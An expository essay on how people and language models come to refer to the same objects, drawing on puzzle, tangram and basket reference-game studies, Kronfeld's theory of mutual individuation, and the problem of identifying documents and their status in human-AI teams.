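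In the shared-view condition, the Helper gets a snapshot of the Worker's board whenever the Worker reports a move. In the non-shared-view condition, the Helper has only the Worker's messages. Forty people took part, each paired with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. Each condition had twenty people, ten as Helpers and ten as Workers.

Pairs made an exact copy of the pattern significantly more often with the shared view (χ² = 11.57, p < 0.001). They did not improve significantly from one puzzle to the next in either condition.

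When human pairs lose a shared view, they usually talk more and check more. The human-AI pairs used about as many words with or without a shared view, and they made fewer clarifications and corrections without one, when they needed them most. A possible reason appears in the message logs. One Worker without a shared view placed a piece and asked whether that was right. The model replied that it couldn't see the board and went on to the next instruction without asking what the board looked like. Poelitz and colleagues suspect that people gave up asking because the model did so little with their questions.

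The model also lost track of corrections. One Helper asked it to place a cream piece with horizontal lines and then to rotate it by 90 degrees. In a later puzzle, the model placed the same piece and the Helper had to ask for the same rotation. The model identified the right piece both times, but the second time it didn't apply what the Helper had told it about that piece.

With the shared view, human Helpers used fewer words over time, as Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs would have predicted. The model as Helper used fewer words over time only without the shared view, apparently because it did less to check understanding. It also kept writing phrases like "the pink piece with a checkerboard pattern" when "the checkerboard" would have been enough. Most of the phrases for pieces came only from the model, and the small number that both partners used shrank over time.

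The clearest convention came from the model. To move a piece, it had to write a command containing the piece's number, and it often mentioned these numbers in its messages. Some Helpers adopted them and wrote instructions such as "put ID0 on 0,0". So people adapted to the model's way of referring to the pieces much more than the model adapted to theirs. Poelitz and colleagues stress that these findings apply to GPT-4.1 and that other models may behave differently.

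### What the Helper and the Worker have to believe

The philosopher Amichai Kronfeld proposed a condition for successful reference that fits the puzzle well. As Garin (2007), in *A Computational Model of Reference*, explains it, the speaker and the hearer must mutually believe that they are thinking of the same object. Kronfeld called this mutual individuation. A belief is mutual if both partners have it, each believes that the other has it, and so on. If *S* stands for "we are thinking of the same piece", and B_H and B_W for what the Helper and the Worker believe, the series begins:

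B_H S, B_W S, B_H B_W S, B_W B_H S, …

Nobody works through an endless series of beliefs like this. Garin points out that the later ones all follow from taking something to be common ground.

Kronfeld required no mutual belief about the object except that both partners are thinking of it, whereas Herbert Clark and Catherine Marshall had required the partners to mutually believe that the speaker's description fits the object. Kronfeld's weaker requirement seems right, since Ben knew whom Ana meant by "the surgeon" although he believed the man was a vet.

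But mutual individuation depends only on belief, and the belief may be false, as it would be if Ines and Walter stood in the fog beside two different vans. It may also be true by luck, as when Jones thought Smith was still talking about the man on the train. To rely on each other, the Helper and the Worker also need good grounds for the belief.

A dialogue can provide these grounds. In *A Computational Model Of Referring*, Appelt and Kronfeld (1987) say that a hearer must recognise that the speaker is referring to something and then identify it in whatever way the occasion requires. A Worker who reads "the spiral" can at once form a representation of whatever piece the Helper means, much as Pollock's listener did with the white car. But to be of any use, the Worker must also find that piece among the 24.

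One exchange from the shared-view condition, with a person as Helper, shows how the partners get there:

| What happens | Do they have the same piece in mind? | Can each rely on the other to mean it? |
|---|---|---|
| The person asks for "spiral in top left". | Not yet. The model still has to find the piece. | No |
| The model places a piece and reports that the spiral is now at the top left. The person gets a snapshot. | Yes, if the model chose the right piece. | The person can, after checking the snapshot. The model doesn't yet know whether the person is satisfied. |
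| The person asks for the checkerboard "to the right of it". | Yes | Yes. By going on, the person has accepted the placement, and both can use "it" for the spiral. |

The person and the model securely share a referent once the model has picked out the right piece, but their coordination is secure only when the person carries on with the puzzle. By then, neither needs a further premise about which piece "it" refers to.

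Now suppose that the Worker's pieces include two spirals, one clockwise and one anticlockwise, and that the Helper has no snapshot. The model places the wrong one and reports that the spiral is at the top left. It would have written the same report if it had placed the right one, so the Helper has no reason to suspect a mistake. The Helper asks for the checkerboard to the right of "it", and the two carry on without noticing that they mean different pieces. One Helper without a shared view specified a clockwise spiral starting from the centre of the tile, apparently to avoid this problem.

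Even in the successful exchange, the partners may represent the piece in different ways. The person identifies it from the picture of the finished pattern, while the model represents it as a numbered item that it can move. Neither Kronfeld's condition nor the puzzle requires them to share a content in this sense.

### An ice skater or some triangles

Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, used ten tangrams and a newer model, GPT-5. The partners took turns to describe a figure, and each figure came up five times. The table compares the first round of ten figures with the last:

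| Pair | Correct choices | Words per description |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% to 93% | 20 to 6 |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% to 70% | about 30 by the end |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% to 99% | 58 to 56 |

The copies clearly learned something from working together, since they got almost half the figures wrong at first. But they hardly shortened their descriptions. Jones and colleagues point out that a model has no natural reason to save words, whereas typing takes effort for a person.

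The mixed pairs had a different difficulty. People mostly described the figures by analogy, calling one "the ice skater", for example, while GPT-5 more often described the shapes that made up a figure. When working with a person, GPT-5 was also no more likely to repeat a successful description than a failed one.

In a second experiment, Jones and colleagues instructed GPT-5 to use short analogies. Its messages became as short as people's, and it did start to repeat the descriptions that worked. Mixed pairs became somewhat more accurate but remained well behind pairs of people. Jones and colleagues conclude that partners need to interpret what they see in similar ways, as well as have a similar style. For example, the description "the ice skater" helps only if both partners see the same figure as a skater.

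### The wrong basket

In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) report observing a model act on the wrong object. A director described twelve baskets one at a time, and a matcher had to pick them out from a set of sixteen and put them in order. They did this for four rounds with the same baskets, and either partner could be a person or GPT-5.2.

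Pairs of people improved their accuracy from 80 to over 90 per cent. One pair settled on "scary rodent" for a basket after discussing several other descriptions of it, and another referred to a basket as the one they had worked hard on last time. When the model directed a person, accuracy began at 85 per cent and fell by about 15 points a round, partly because the model sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order.

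The most revealing errors occurred when both partners were models. Sometimes the matcher asked for confirmation, the director gave a suitable correction, and the matcher still placed the wrong basket. At other times, the director repeated an expression that had worked in an earlier round, but the matcher chose a different basket, so the partners were no longer using the expression for the same thing.

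This may be partly because the models kept the text of earlier rounds but not the pictures. A person who reads "the tall hamper" in an old message can usually remember what it looked like, but a model has no visual memory beyond what is in its prompt. The models could therefore have had the words without anything to connect them to a particular basket. In a follow-up, *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Paige and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of models the pictures from every earlier round, and accuracy was high throughout. The two studies differed in other ways too, so this doesn't prove that the missing pictures caused the errors.

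The follow-up also tested the effect of prompting. GPT-5.5's conversations averaged 710 words a round when it was prompted to be informative but concise. With a forceful instruction to shorten them, its descriptions of all twelve baskets fell from a total of 59 words in the first round to 33 in the fifth. By then the pairs were repeating the same labels exactly, such as "bunny red eye", and getting 97.5 per cent of baskets right. Training can have a similar effect. In *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025), models trained on examples of people forming conventions shortened their messages by up to 26 per cent, though they still formed conventions less readily than people do.

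A short label is weaker evidence of a pact coming from a model than from a person. Between people, it suggests that the speaker is relying on what the partner remembers, but a model may produce the same label because its prompt includes an instruction to be brief.

### What a correct choice can show

A correct choice is good evidence that two partners had the same object in mind, but it can be luck. Zeng, Li and colleagues found that a model acting as the matcher sometimes placed the right basket even though the director had described it wrongly. Anyone who checked only the final order of the baskets would have counted these cases as successful communication.

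A long run of correct choices is hard to explain by luck, but it doesn't show how the partners achieved it. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* describes a way to test whether they relied on their history together. The researchers paired what one partner said about a figure with what someone in a different conversation said about the same figure at a similar stage. Both speakers had talked about the figure before, but not with each other. If the original partners' shared wording depends on their history, it should largely disappear in these artificial pairs.

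Among people, the odds that a turn contained wording shared with the partner were nearly seven times higher in real pairs than in artificial ones. With GPT-5, about 98 per cent of turns contained shared wording in both real and artificial pairs. The real GPT-5 pairs identified the right figure in 95 per cent of rounds, but they would have described it in much the same words to any other copy of GPT-5.

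This is evidence that the copies had no pact, but not that they had no shared content. If two copies describe a figure as a lime-green crown with three prongs before they have exchanged a word, a role theorist could say that they thought of it in the same way from the start, like the Greeks and the Atlanteans with Venus. By contrast, people who agree to call a figure "the batman" have a pact, but one of them may see a cape where the other sees wings.

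Better tests would check whether partners keep track of the object when its description changes. An experimenter could add a figure that looks almost the same, or tell one partner that an earlier description was wrong, and see whether both still pick out the original. Success would be evidence that their representations have similar roles, at least in the situations tested. But it couldn't rule out the duplicates in Pollock's argument, since either duplicate would lead to the correct choice.

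### Piece numbers and file paths

In practice, numbering things is often easier than agreeing on descriptions of them. In the benchmark, "ID 10" picks out the same piece for the person and the model as long as nobody changes the numbering. But a Helper can't learn from the number what the piece looks like. A Helper who remembers the wrong number will ask for the wrong piece and get it, and the pattern will be wrong.

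Kronfeld thought that computer models of language left out this problem. According to Garin, they relied on what Kronfeld called the standard-name assumption, that every object has a standard name which everyone in the conversation knows. Referring to something then only requires matching a phrase with a name. This doesn't explain how anyone connects the name with the object, or how people talk about something that is new to one of them. It also fails when someone has two names for one thing, as the bank did when it kept two files on Lucie.

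Agents that work with files have similar problems. Suppose Hanna asks an agent to correct the opening time in the festival programme, and it replies that it will edit the file at /festival/programme.txt. Hanna can open that file to see which one the agent means. This removes most of the ambiguity, but a path identifies a place, not a document. If a colleague replaces the file overnight, the same path leads to a different document, much as *the-cup-I-am-drinking-from* stands for a different cup each day. If someone has sent the printer a copy from another folder, the agent may correct a file that nobody will print.

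A system could instead identify the document by a hash, a code computed from its contents. If Hanna and the agent have the same hash, they almost certainly have the same text. But correcting even a comma changes the hash, so it can't identify the document across revisions. A permanent record number can still identify the document after it is revised, as long as nobody reuses the number for another document.

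None of these identifiers establishes that this is the programme Hanna meant. The agent could check by telling her that the file is dated last year, or by quoting its opening line. It would also help to record what they had agreed. *A Dynamic-Semantics Framework for Grounding Human Referring Expressions in Visual Perceptual Data* (2026) proposes software for reference games that keeps separate lists of names the partners have settled on, names they are still negotiating and names they have ruled out. An agent with such lists could mark its first guess about "the programme" as still under negotiation until Hanna agreed to it.

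### When the file stays the same and the project changes

Hanna and the agent may both have the right file and still go wrong, because the file no longer has the role in the project that it once had. Lindley, Burlin and colleagues found this in their own work at Microsoft Research (*Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams*, 2026). Between March and October 2026, they kept their goals, specifications and meeting transcripts in a shared store open to both people and agents. The agents checked the goal and specification files first, but the team often changed its plans in meetings without updating those files. The 186 meeting transcripts also made it hard to know what an agent was relying on. As a result, everyone could refer to the same goal file even though it sometimes didn't contain the team's current goal.

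Lindley and colleagues also studied two other teams. In a scientific team, an agent asked questions one at a time before it began an analysis, and three members gave three different answers to one of them. In a machine-learning team, people believed they were pursuing the same objective but understood its priorities differently, and often didn't notice until the next meeting. These cases come from small groups, and they used them to develop their proposals, not to test them.

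One proposal is for teams to track a document's status as well as its location, including whether it is current or historical, whether later work has superseded it, and who accepts it. A fixed label wouldn't be enough, because the status can change and colleagues may disagree about it. Checking everything would take too much time, so the proposal is to check before an action that would be hard to undo, or when one person or agent hands work to another.

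If Hanna's agent finds a document headed "final programme", for example, it can correct the opening time and show her the change. But it should ask her whether the programme is still final before it orders five thousand copies.
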